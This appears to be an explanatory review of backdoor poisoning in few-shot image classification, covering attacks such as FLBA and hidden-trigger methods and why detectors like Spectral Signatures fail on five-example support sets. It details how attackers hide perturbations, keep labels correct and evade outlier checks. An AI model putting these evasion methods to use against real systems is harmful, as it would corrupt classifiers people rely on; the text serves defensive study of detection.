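# Detecting Backdoors in Few-Shot Learning from Anomalous Support Examples and Perturbations

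## How does few-shot learning work, and where can a backdoor enter?

In few-shot learning, a model learns to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples. An ordinary image classifier may need thousands of pictures of every class, whereas a few-shot classifier starts from a network that has already learned general visual features from plentiful data and adapts to a new class from perhaps one or five pictures. The approach suits subjects with few labelled pictures, such as rare species or uncommon diseases.

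Learning from so few examples also creates a security problem. If five pictures define a class, whoever supplies one of them controls a fifth of the evidence. An attacker can use that picture to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the answer the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears. Many defences look for examples, or changes to examples, that do not fit the rest. The hard case for them is an attacker who keeps every label correct, changes the pictures too slightly for anyone to see, and shows the trigger only later. No published experiment appears to have tested a detector of anomalous examples directly on that case, so much of what can be said about it is inferred from related results.

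### The few-shot task

In few-shot learning, a model adapts to new classes using labelled examples, called the support set, and then classifies unlabelled inputs, called queries. An "N-way K-shot" task has N new classes and K labelled examples of each, so the support set contains N × K examples (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017, *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*).

Suppose a birdwatcher wants software to tell apart five species that were not in its original training data, and has five photographs of each. This is a 5-way 5-shot task. The 25 photographs, labeled with their species names, are the support set. A new photograph that the model must assign to one of the five species is a query.

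Researchers usually simulate such tasks with miniImageNet, which has 100 classes of 600 images each. The common split reserves 64 classes for training the underlying network, 16 for tuning and 20 for testing. An experimenter picks five of the test classes at random, draws a support set and some queries from them, records the accuracy, and repeats. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, averaged each result over 600 such trials, each with 16 queries per class.

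### What the model does with the support set

Every method discussed here relies on an encoder, a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Good encoders give similar vectors to images of the same class. The methods fall into three families, which differ in how much of the network they adjust using the support set.

Baseline++, which Chen and colleagues introduced as a deliberately simple method, freezes the encoder and trains only a new final layer on the support set. That layer holds one weight vector $w_j$ for each class. It scores an image $x$ with features $f(x)$ by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

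$$s_j = \frac{f(x)\cdot w_j}{\|f(x)\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, which give the prediction. Poisoned support examples cannot alter the encoder here, but they can pull the weight vectors towards any feature that separates the labelled examples, and a trigger may be such a feature.

MAML, the method of Finn and colleagues, adapts all the weights. Its training searches for starting weights $\theta$ from which one or a few steps of gradient descent produce a good classifier for a new task. With a step size $\alpha$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that measures the error on the support set, a single step is

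$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta)$$

Each support example contributes to the gradient, so a poisoned one can shift every layer. Adaptation also changes the features somewhat, so defenders who inspect only the features computed before adaptation may miss something in those the adapted model uses.

Prototypical networks, or ProtoNet for short, do no training on the support set at all. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, represent each class $k$ by the mean feature vector of its support examples $S_k$, which they call its prototype:

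$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in S_k} f(x_i)$$

The model measures the distance from a query's features to each prototype and gives the nearest class the highest probability. The support set affects this prediction only through the prototypes, which are the means of each class's support features.

Altering one support image can change how the model classifies a query. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers per image, and the five support images of species A land at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). Their mean, the prototype of A, is (0, 0). If the prototype of species B is at (4, 0), the border between the two species is the line where the first coordinate is 2. An attacker alters the fifth image so that its features move from (0, 0) to (5, 0). The prototype of A moves to (1, 0), one fifth as far as the altered image moved. The border moves to 2.5, so the model now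 assigns a query at (2.2, 0) to A instead of B.

With K examples per class, moving one of them by a displacement $d$ moves the prototype by $d/K$, so in a 1-shot task the prototype moves by the full $d$. An attacker can also move the prototype to (1, 0) less conspicuously by shifting all five images of A one unit to the right. Moving a single image far enough to have the same effect leaves it four units from its nearest neighbour, but the common shift leaves the distances among the five unchanged, so looking for outliers within the class will not detect it.

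These displacements are in feature space, and their size need not match the size of the change in the picture. Attackers have long known how to compute imperceptible pixel changes that make a network misclassify an image. These changes work by moving the image's features a long way.

### What counts as a backdoor

The vocabulary of backdoors comes largely from work on ordinary classifiers trained on plenty of data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described a network that performs well on most inputs, including those a user holds back for testing, but misbehaves on inputs with a secret property chosen by the attacker. They called this property the trigger. In one demonstration, a traffic-sign classifier classified stop signs with a special sticker as speed-limit signs. Adding a backdoor with this kind of trigger, such as a yellow Post-it note, reduced the classifier's accuracy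 on clean images by less than 1%.

Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered queries that receive the label the attacker chose, called the target label. Benign accuracy (BA) is the attacked model's accuracy on clean queries. Both are needed because a broken 5-way classifier that gives every query the target label has an ASR of 100%, but its BA is 20% if the queries are evenly spread over the classes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, gave the example of an attacker who wants an ASR above 90% while preserving accuracy on clean test data.

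Attackers who poison the training data can either change the labels or leave them correct. In dirty-label poisoning, they typically take images from other classes, add the trigger and relabel them as the target class, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with that class. A person inspecting the images would see the mismatch, such as a wolf labelled as a bowl. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters images but every label stays correct. This makes it harder to teach the model to associate the trigger with the target class, because the model can already predict the label from the genuine features of the class.

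Backdoors differ from an older kind of poisoning that only makes a model worse. Gu and colleagues discuss an attack on collaborative training in which an adversary who poisons 10% of the data causes one class to be misclassified 99% of the time. They point out that a validation set, labelled examples kept aside for checking, would expose the damage. A backdoored model passes the same check because the validation images don't contain the trigger.

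The distinction matters because the best-known detector for support sets was built for the older kind of damage. *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who wants to destroy the classifier's ability to recognize one class. The attacker uses no trigger, but perturbs all the support images of that class until the model assigns most genuine queries from it to other classes, no matter which. The paper also reports an "attack success rate", but this is the share of ordinary queries from the attacked class that the model gets wrong, so it is not comparable with the ASR of a backdoor. A later paper, *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021), extends the detector to more kinds of filter and again aims at adversarial support samples.

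A backdoor must leave the classification of clean queries mostly unchanged, so it plausibly disturbs the support features less than an attack that must ruin accuracy on a class. A detector tuned to the second kind of attack may therefore be worse at detecting backdoors. Tan and colleagues' experiments neither confirm nor refute this inference.

Few-shot users also struggle to check whether a model's ordinary accuracy has fallen. Someone with 25 labelled photographs has few to spare for validation. Even with another 25 for testing, and a true accuracy of about 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about nine percentage points. A drop of six or seven points would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

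### Three ways in

An attacker can reach a few-shot model through its support set, through its pretrained encoder, or through training that several users share.

In *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) concentrate on backdoors that enter through the support set. They assume that the pretraining data is public and clean, or that the user takes a trustworthy pretrained model from a reputable source. Privacy and copyright make images of the new classes hard to collect, however, and a practitioner who cannot gather enough may accept some from a source he knows to be risky. An owner of images could also use the same mechanism defensively, by planting a backdoor in them and later testing a suspect model for it to learn whether someone had trained on the images without permission.

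A backdoor can enter through the encoder if that assumption of clean pretraining fails, and a user who downloads a tampered encoder may carry its backdoor into every task built on it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single malicious participant can insert a backdoor into a shared model in federated learning, where many users train one model together by exchanging weight updates. In both cases the support set may be clean, in which case inspecting it would not reveal the backdoor.

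### Why the older attacks did poorly

Liu and colleagues tried six established attacks on 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet and found that they worked less well than on ordinary classifiers, even though each example in a support set carries a lot of weight. Four of the attacks use wrong labels. BadNet, from *BadNets*, stamps a small patch on the image. Blended, which descends from Chen and colleagues' study of targeted backdoors, mixes a faint pattern into it. Refool imitates a reflection, and WaNet warps the image slightly. The other two attacks, Label-Consistent and TUAP, keep the labels correct but leave a visible pattern on the support images.

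| Attack | Labels | Baseline++ ASR / BA (%) | MAML ASR / BA (%) | ProtoNet ASR / BA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | correct | 19.2 / 71.4 | 18.1 / 65.2 | 17.3 / 69.9 |
| BadNet | wrong | 36.2 / 64.4 | 50.4 / 53.6 | 20.6 / 49.9 |
| Blended | wrong | 52.3 / 62.9 | 65.6 / 54.3 | 21.1 / 50.5 |
| Refool | wrong | 69.8 / 65.3 | 50.4 / 54.1 | 17.1 / 51.1 |
| WaNet | wrong | 59.7 / 46.2 | 44.0 / 54.0 | 20.7 / 26.3 |
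| Label-Consistent | correct | 14.5 / 55.1 | 26.4 / 62.3 | not run |
| TUAP | correct | 34.8 / 64.9 | 77.1 / 58.6 | not run |

The top row shows how often a clean model predicts the target label, which is about one time in five because there are five classes and the model has learned nothing about the trigger. BadNet's 36.2% on Baseline++ is therefore only 17 points above the clean model's rate, and Blended's 52.3% is 33 points above it.

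The older attacks perform poorly in few-shot learning, but they can still do harm. Refool reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 69.8% on Baseline++ while lowering accuracy by six points, and TUAP reached 77.1% on MAML. On tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark with 608 classes, the best of the older attacks had an ASR of 75.6%. Users therefore cannot safely assume that a small support set protects against backdoors. The comparison also omits the poisoning rate for the figures in the table, which matters because the results depend on it.

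On ProtoNet, by contrast, none of the four dirty-label attacks raised ASR more than four points above the no-attack level, but each cut accuracy by about 19 points or more. Liu and colleagues attribute the low ASR to the fact that ProtoNet does not train on the support set. Judging by the prototype formula, accuracy probably fell because mislabelled images are averaged into the wrong class's prototype and shift it, so the attempted backdoors in effect became a cruder form of poisoning that lowers accuracy. The two clean-label attacks do not apply directly to ProtoNet, because they compute their perturbations from the output of a trained classifier, which ProtoNet lacks.

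For the methods that do train on the support set, Liu and colleagues attribute the attacks' low success to overfitting. When they plotted the encoder's features for clean images and for copies with triggers, the two groups lay close together, and closest for BadNet. Separating such groups takes a fine boundary, which a model can learn from thousands of examples but not from 25. If the attacker poisons few images, the classifier fits the clean features and doesn't learn the trigger. If he poisons many, it fits the trigger and fails to learn the clean features of the class. Clean-label attacks suffer more from this because they can poison only the five images of the target class. Enlarging BadNet's trigger from 6 × 6 to 26 × 26 pixels, on images of 84 × 84, raised its ASR only from 33.3% to 37.8%.

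Poisoned samples are also harder to hide in a small support set. In Chen and colleagues' study of face recognition, about 50 poisoned samples in a training set of around 600,000 were enough to exceed 90% ASR. That is one sample in 12,000, which someone browsing the data is unlikely to find. In a 5-way 5-shot task, the smallest dirty-label attack that Liu and colleagues considered alters one image in each class, a poisoning rate of 20%. For clean-label attacks, they also count one altered image among the target class's five as 20%. Abbasi and colleagues define the poisoning rate over the whole support set, so by their definition that single image would be 4%.

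A person can look through 25 photographs in a minute and would easily notice a wolf labelled as a bowl, or a coloured square that recurs in the corner of several pictures. Liu and colleagues support this with sample images rather than a test on human viewers, so the claim is reasonable but not measured. Detection also depends on the user knowing the subject. A birdwatcher would catch a mislabelled heron, but a technician might well not notice a mislabelled tissue sample. Liu and colleagues' own attack, FLBA, avoids both signs by hiding its perturbations in correctly labelled images.

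### What a detector can inspect

A detector can look for some traces of a backdoor before the model adapts. It can compare each label with the content of its image, which helps against dirty-label poisoning but not when the labels are correct. It can examine the pixels for a recurring patch or unusual noise. It can also pass the support images through the encoder and check whether any feature vector is unusually far from the others in its class, though this test is only as reliable as the encoder.

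After adaptation, a defender can study the model's weights or probe its outputs for signs that one class has become suspiciously easy to reach. This doesn't require the attacker's data to look strange, but it does require access to the model. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish defenders who have the model's internals or training data from those who can only send it inputs and read the outputs. A few-shot user who assembles the support set and runs the adaptation on their own machine has all of this access, while a customer of a hosted service may have only the outputs.

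Queries come last. The trigger can be absent from every support image, but it must appear in a query to activate the backdoor. A detector that checks queries is therefore looking in the only place the trigger has to appear, but by then the model has already learned the backdoor and the attack is under way.

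## How does a hidden-perturbation backdoor avoid being seen in the support set?

In a hidden-perturbation backdoor, the attacker leaves the trigger out of the support set and instead alters correctly labelled images so slightly that they look unchanged. However, the encoder gives the altered images features that are closer to those of images carrying the trigger. The model adapts to these features, and the attacker adds the trigger only later, to a query.

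The main example in few-shot learning is the Few-shot Learning Backdoor Attack (FLBA), which Liu and colleagues published in March 2024. Kato, Takahashi and Suzuki had already studied backdoors in the family of methods that includes MAML, in *Backdoor poisoning attacks against few-shot classifiers based on meta-learning* (2023). FLBA hides its trigger using an approach from older work on ordinary classifiers.

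### The attack that FLBA adapts

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, considered a user who downloads a pretrained network and trains a new final layer on images from the web. Their attacker alters images of the target class until the features of each are close to those of an image from another class with a small coloured patch pasted on. No pixel value changes by more than 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, so a picture of a terrier still looks like the same terrier. The user trains on it with its correct label, and the model learns to associate the patch's features with terriers, even though no training image contains the patch.

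With plenty of data, the method worked well in a narrow setting. Saha and colleagues trained classifiers to separate two ImageNet classes, adding 100 altered images to 800 clean ones of the target class. The altered images lowered accuracy on patched images of the other class from 98.7% to 43.7%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by only about one point. In a 20-class task, ASR was 69.3% when the patch had to work on one chosen class, but 30.7% when it had to work on all of them.

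The altered images were also hard to find. Saha and colleagues used Spectral Signatures, a test that flags outliers among a class's features as possible poisoned images, and specified which class to inspect. In eight of ten class pairs, the test found none of the 100 altered images.

The same attack nearly failed in few-shot learning. When Liu and colleagues ran it on 5-way 5-shot tasks, its ASR was 26.8% on Baseline++ and 21.7% on MAML, compared with 19.2% and 18.1% for clean models. It also reduced accuracy on clean queries by 12 and 9 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the attack's arbitrary trigger and its need for many poisoned samples. They describe those samples as coming from the non-target classes, but Saha and colleagues altered only target-class images. The attack probably also struggled because the trigger had to work on queries from every class, a setting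 where it was already weak with hundreds of altered images.

### A trigger far from ordinary features

In FLBA, the attacker designs the patch for a particular encoder instead of using an arbitrary one. The older triggers barely move an image's features, but the FLBA patch moves them a long way, into a region that clean images do not occupy. A coarse boundary is then enough to separate clean and triggered images, and a model can learn such a boundary from 25 examples.

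The attacker still has to associate that distant region with the target class without showing the patch. FLBA does this by perturbing the support images. It moves the features of target-class images towards those the trigger would produce, and moves the features of images from other classes away from them. Another term in the calculation penalises large departures from each image's original features, so that the adapted model still recognises clean queries. Every pixel stays within 8/255 of its original value, about 3% of the full brightness range.

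A small ProtoNet example shows why slight shifts can be enough. Suppose the prototype of species A is at (0, 0), that of species B is at (4, 0), and the trigger sends queries to (2, 10), a squared distance of 104 from both prototypes. The attacker moves all of A's support features up by one unit and all of B's down by one. The squared distance from a triggered query to A becomes 85 and the squared distance to B becomes 125, so the model assigns the query to A. Clean queries at (1, 0) and (3, 0) still go to A and B.

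More generally, if the attacker adds a displacement $u$ to the prototype of A and subtracts it from that of B, A's advantage in squared distance for a query with features $z$ grows by

$$4\,u\cdot(z-m)$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the original prototypes. The gain is large for a triggered query, because $z$ lies far from $m$ in the direction of $u$, and small for clean queries, which lie near $m$ in that direction. An attacker with a sufficiently distant trigger therefore needs to move the support features only a little. The numbers here are invented, and Liu and colleagues do not report how far the support features moved in their experiments. That distance would be among the most useful facts for anyone building a detector.

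### What remains for a defender to find

FLBA gets past the checks a careful person would try first. Every label matches its picture, so looking for mislabelled examples finds nothing. Looking for a recurring patch in the support set also fails, because the patch appears only on queries.

The attack also removes the clean majority. Many methods for finding poisoned data assume that most examples are clean and look for the few that differ. Invisible changes are less likely to be discovered, so an attacker has less reason to limit the number of poisoned images, and FLBA alters all 25. A detector that compares the five images of a class with one another then has no clean image to use as a reference.

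The attack still leaves three traces. The features of the support images have shifted, although perhaps not by much. The pixels of these images contain added noise of up to 8/255. The query image contains a visible trigger, a 16 × 16 patch that covers about 3.6% of its 84 × 84 pixels. The attacker cannot shrink this patch freely, because ASR depends on its size. On Baseline++, ASR rose from 36.6% with a 6 × 6 patch to 99.1% with a 26 × 26 patch.

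The attacker has more control over the shift in features. Liu and colleagues varied the weight of the term that keeps features near their originals and found a gradual trade-off. The strongest protection they tried gave an ASR of 82.1% and a BA of 67.1%, while the weakest gave 94.4% and 63.1%. An attacker who fears inspection could therefore probably reduce the shift and still succeed most of the time. In the same test, the weights they give as their standard setting produced an ASR of 92.7% and a BA of 64.2%, which is slightly inconsistent with their main Baseline++ results of 89.1% and 65.5%.

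Liu and colleagues did not test whether human viewers can see the perturbations. The backdoor survived the defences they tried: Neural Cleanse (which searches an adapted model for a trigger), further fine-tuning, and changes to colour and brightness. But none of these defences checks the support set for anomalies.

### How well the attack worked

The main experiments used 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, with ResNet12, a small convolutional network, as the encoder. Liu and colleagues evaluated 600 random tasks, repeated the evaluation five times and averaged the results. Besides Baseline++, MAML and ProtoNet, they attacked six other few-shot methods, two from each family.

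| Method | How it uses the support set | ASR, clean → attacked (%) | BA, clean → attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | fine-tuning | 19.2 → 89.1 | 71.4 → 65.5 |
| SKD | fine-tuning | 20.2 → 60.4 | 66.4 → 60.2 |
| Negcos | fine-tuning | 19.9 → 82.0 | 78.7 → 67.4 |
| MAML | meta-learned adaptation | 18.1 → 81.2 | 65.2 → 63.6 |
| R2D2 | meta-learned adaptation | 19.7 → 87.3 | 73.7 → 61.1 |
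| LEO | meta-learned adaptation | 19.9 → 79.3 | 69.3 → 53.9 |
| ProtoNet | comparison with queries | 17.3 → 60.1 | 69.9 → 61.6 |
| DN4 | comparison with queries | 20.0 → 60.6 | 75.2 → 62.3 |
| RENet | comparison with queries | 21.1 → 68.2 | 69.1 → 66.7 |

FLBA raised ASR by at least 40 points on every method. It was generally weaker on methods that only compare queries with support images, but the trigger still worked on about three in five queries. ProtoNet, which had resisted the older dirty-label attacks, is therefore vulnerable to FLBA.

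The attack needs very little data. In a 1-shot task, where each class has a single image, the attack success rate was 77.1%. It rose with more examples per class and levelled off after about 15. The 1-shot case is awkward for a detector because there is no second image of the class to compare with the first.

Stronger encoders did not prevent the attack. Liu and colleagues tested four image encoders from CLIP, a family of networks pretrained on a very large collection of captioned pictures. ASR ranged from 81.8% to 99.9% and exceeded the Baseline++ result on three of the four. Liu and colleagues suggest that because CLIP separates the classes so well, a trigger has more room to move away from all of them. BA on these encoders was between 86.6% and 95.9%, but they give no clean accuracy for comparison, so the attack's effect on accuracy is unknown.

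### Would a user notice the lost accuracy?

The attack lowered BA by less than two points on MAML, about six on Baseline++, and about eight on ProtoNet. The drop exceeded ten points on four of the nine methods and reached 15 on LEO. Liu and colleagues describe accuracy as well preserved, which is fair for MAML and RENet but generous for LEO.

Such a loss of accuracy is easy to see in a table, where the clean result is listed beside it, but a real user has only the attacked model. To measure clean accuracy on the same classes, the user would need a support set known to be clean, and would then have no need for the suspect one. Published averages are a poor substitute because accuracy depends heavily on which classes a task contains. For example, a birdwatcher's model may score 65% because the five species it was given are similar warblers, even if there was no attack.

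Even a user who knew exactly what accuracy to expect would need about 375 labelled test images to have an 80% chance of detecting Baseline++'s drop in accuracy, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. ProtoNet's drop would take about 200 images and MAML's about 5,500. Someone with 375 labelled photographs of five species would have little need for few-shot learning. A user with slightly more data than usual could detect only a drop as large as LEO's, which would take about 60 images.

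### Which altered images matter most

Liu and colleagues also poisoned parts of the support set separately, using Baseline++. Altering only the five target-class images gave an ASR of 54.0%. Altering only the 20 images of the other classes gave 73.8%, and altering all 25 gave 89.1%.

The 73.8% figure means that the attacker can plant a fairly reliable backdoor for species A without touching any photograph of A. A user who notices that the model keeps classifying strange queries as A, and examines A's photographs, will find five clean images. To catch this version of the attack, a detector must therefore examine every class, including those the attacker does not want the model to predict. This version also reduces accuracy less than the full attack does, with a BA of 69.4% against 71.4% for the clean model.

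The experiment doesn't show why the other classes matter more. Part of the reason may be that they had 20 altered images instead of five, since ASR rose with the number of poisoned images in both groups.

The results also indicate that the attacker must control all the images to achieve the full effect. Someone who supplies photographs of only one species can still plant a backdoor that makes the model classify queries as that species, but it will work on only about half of the queries. Collecting some classes from trusted sources therefore reduces the danger but does not remove it.

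### Does the attacker need to know the encoder?

FLBA depends on the attacker knowing the victim's encoder. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the same pretrained encoder as the victim and knows which few-shot method the victim will use. When they built perturbations for one encoder and tested them on another, ASR fell to about 20% on average, which is chance level for a 5-way task. Building perturbations for several encoders at once raised it to just over 40%. These tests covered only three convolutional networks, so they are weak evidence about transfer among large modern encoders.

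This limits the attack, but users often make the encoder easy to guess. An attacker can download a reputable public encoder as easily as the user can. If most users in a field rely on the same few encoders, an attacker who prepares images for the most popular one will sometimes guess correctly. Using a less predictable encoder would help, although the ensemble result suggests that it protects only partially.

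Results from ordinary training show that such attacks are much harder when the attacker knows less and cannot design the trigger. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, used real objects such as sunglasses as triggers for face recognition. Their attacker knew the architecture of the victim's network but had no access to its training. They altered 5% of the target person's photographs and tested five pairs of people. With the strongest of three methods and a perturbation bound of 8/255, the same as FLBA's, ASR was below 23% for four of the pairs. Doubling the bound to 16/255 raised ASR for those pairs to between 85% and 98%. The fifth pair was vulnerable even at 8/255, which Dao and colleagues attribute to glasses in the target person's own photographs. Attacks on animal classification were much less successful, with a best ASR of about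 36%. FLBA's success at 8/255 therefore probably depends considerably on its custom-designed trigger and its access to the encoder.

More recent attacks have relaxed the requirement in other settings. *CBV* (2026), a clean-label attack on large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, uses a surrogate network in place of the victim's own. It reports ASRs between 82% and 88% across four surrogates and four victim models, so the choice of surrogate hardly mattered. Because the victims were all vision-language models, this result does not show that perturbations would transfer between the encoders of few-shot classifiers.

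*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses no surrogate. Its trigger is a faint, fixed pattern that makes neighbouring pixels alternately lighter and darker. Neighbouring pixels in natural photographs usually have similar brightness, so this pattern is statistically unusual even at low strength. The attacker can work out the pattern without access to any model or training image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures, adding the pattern to 20 images at a strength of 10/255 gave an ASR of 95.7%. A single poisoned image gave 74.4%.

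Yang and colleagues report no test of whether one poisoned support image would be enough to plant a backdoor in a few-shot task. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the network learned its features from scratch, so it could learn to respond to the pattern. Baseline++ and ProtoNet keep the encoder fixed during adaptation. If the encoder's features barely change when the pattern is present, the model can learn almost nothing about the pattern from the support set.

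Yang and colleagues tested pretrained networks, with ASRs of 79% to 85%, but under conditions far from few-shot learning. They retrained every weight on a dataset of about 129,000 images and poisoned 520 of the target class's 1,300. The networks had also seen all the classes during pretraining. An attacker evidently does not need to know the encoder when the victim trains extensively on poisoned data. For few-shot adaptation, the evidence still suggests that the attacker does need to know it, because FLBA fell to chance on an unfamiliar encoder and nobody appears to have tried Checkerboard in that setting.

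Checkerboard would also leave different traces. Its poisoned training images contain the trigger itself, too faint to attract attention, so it is not strictly a hidden-perturbation backdoor. The same faint pattern activates the backdoor, so queries carry no conspicuous patch like FLBA's. Spectral Signatures again found none of the poisoned images, and on CIFAR-10 it wrongly flagged 15% of the clean ones.

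A defender who knows what to look for can weaken the attack by blurring the images strongly enough to remove fine detail. This reduced ASR to almost zero on CIFAR-10 and to 10–13% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Yang and colleagues then adapted the attack by using a coarser pattern and more poisoned images, which raised ASR to 51–71% on CIFAR-10 and 53–56% on the ImageNet subset despite the blur.

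## What can ordinary outlier tests find among five examples?

The best-known detectors of poisoned training data were developed on datasets with thousands of examples per class. They flag a small group of examples whose features differ from those of a clean majority. A support set with five images per class gives them very little to compare.

### How the detectors work on large datasets

Activation clustering begins with a network that the defender has trained on the suspect data. The defender passes the training images through it again, records the feature vectors from its last hidden layer, and sorts them by class. For each class, the defender reduces each vector to ten numbers and splits the vectors into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned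 that a network uses different features to classify a genuine speed-limit sign as a speed limit than to classify a stop sign with a trigger as one. The two kinds of image should therefore form separate groups.

K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender needs another rule to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The defender can compare the groups' sizes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, clean classes split into roughly equal groups, or 70/30 at worst, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15. The defender can also use the silhouette score, which measures how much closer the points lie to their own group than to the other. The most reliable but slowest rule was to retrain the network without one group and see how the new network classified that group.

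These tests covered handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, with 10% to 33% of a class poisoned. The clustering separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly. In the reviews, the groups held 4,798 and 479 examples. But every poisoned example had a wrong label. The method also works only if the attacker has poisoned less than half of the class, and the size rule needs an upper limit on the poisoned share. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the groups separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.

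Spectral Signatures, the test that missed most of Saha and colleagues' altered images, looks for a direction instead of a cluster. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, subtract the class mean $c$ from each feature vector $f(x_i)$ and find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most. Each image's outlier score is its squared distance from the mean along that direction:

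$$\tau_i = \big((f(x_i)-c)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, deletes 1.5 times that many of the top-ranked images from each class, and retrains the model. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, 250 poisoned images gave an attack success rate (ASR) of about 90% before filtering. The filter often removed all of them.

Tran and colleagues also proved when the method should work. If the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ is below one half, and no direction has a variance above $\sigma^2$ within either group, then it is enough that the means of the clean and poisoned groups, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, satisfy

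$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The guarantee therefore requires a larger gap when less of the class is poisoned. The gap must be about 5.5σ when a fifth of the class is poisoned and about 24.5σ when 1% is.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the spectral filter failed when a CIFAR-10 class contained only 64 to 256 poisoned images. The filter deleted clean images instead, and the retrained model had a higher ASR than it would have had with no defense. The direction of greatest variation usually reflects natural differences among the images, such as pose or background, while the poison differs along a direction in which clean images vary little.

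SPECTRE corrects for this by rescaling the features. It first compresses them to a smaller number of dimensions, then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean images with a robust method, meaning one that a small share of outliers cannot distort much. It uses these estimates to whiten the data, which stretches or shrinks each direction until clean images vary equally in all of them. The poison's direction then stands out. Finally, each whitened vector $\tilde h_i$ receives the score

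$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\,\tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|-1}\right)$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened vectors. With $\alpha=0$, the score depends on the overall distance from the centre. With a very large $\alpha$, it depends only on the distance along the most stretched direction. Hayase and colleagues used $\alpha=4$ as a compromise. In one test with 250 poisoned images, this left 30 in the data, compared with 69 and 97 at the two extremes.

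SPECTRE also needs an estimate of the poisoned share, and many examples. The guarantee for its robust estimator requires on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples for $d$-dimensional features. CIFAR-10 has far too few examples to meet this requirement with 4,096-dimensional features, so SPECTRE compresses the features first.

Deep k-nearest neighbours (deep k-NN) compares images across classes. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied triggerless attacks that aim to make a model misclassify one particular image. For example, to have an aeroplane classified as a frog, the attacker alters pictures of frogs until their features surround those of the aeroplane. The altered pictures still look like frogs and have the correct label, but their nearest neighbours in feature space are aeroplanes. The defender finds the $k$ nearest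 neighbours of every training image and removes the image if its label is not the most common one among them.

Peri and colleagues advise choosing $k$ greater than twice the number of poisoned images, so that the poisoned images cannot outvote the genuine ones around them. With $k=5{,}000$ on CIFAR-10, the check caught 799 of 800 poisoned images across 16 attacks and removed 0.6% of the clean ones. In their smallest test, with 500 clean images and five poisoned ones, it caught nearly all the poisoned images but also removed 4.3% of the clean ones. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) showed that most poisoned images passed the check when they outnumbered the examples of the class they had moved into.

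| Detector | What it looks for | What must hold about the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | a separate group within a class | less than half of the class; the size rule needs an upper limit on the share |
| Spectral Signatures | images far from the mean in the class's most variable direction | less than half of the class; the defender needs an upper limit on the number |
| SPECTRE | outliers after whitening | a small share that the defender can estimate |
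| Deep k-NN | labels that disagree with nearby images | too few to outvote the genuine images nearby |

### Why five examples are too few

The simplest outlier test measures how many standard deviations each value lies from the mean and flags anything beyond two or three. With five values, it can never flag anything. If four values are 0 and the fifth is 1,000, the mean is 200 and the sample standard deviation is about 447, so the fifth value lies 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. Replacing 1,000 with a million gives the same result, because a more extreme value also increases the standard deviation.

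The limit follows from a short argument. If one of $n$ values deviates from the mean by $D$, the other deviations must add up to $-D$. Their squares are smallest when they share this total equally, and then sum to $D^2/(n-1)$. The sample variance $s^2$ is the sum of all the squares divided by $n-1$, so it is at least $nD^2/(n-1)^2$, which gives

$$\frac{|D|}{s}\le\frac{n-1}{\sqrt n}$$

Among five values, none can lie more than 1.79 sample standard deviations from the mean. A two-sigma rule needs at least six values to flag one, and a three-sigma rule needs at least eleven.

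A defender can avoid the limit by leaving out the suspect image and comparing it with the other four. But four values give a poor estimate of the spread, so for normally distributed data, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate must allow the suspect to lie almost 3.6 standard deviations from the mean of the others. The approach also fails if the attacker alters two images in the same way. Suppose three images have a value of 0 and two have a value of 10. When the defender tests one of the altered images, the other is among the four reference images. Their values have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 5, so the suspect is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean.

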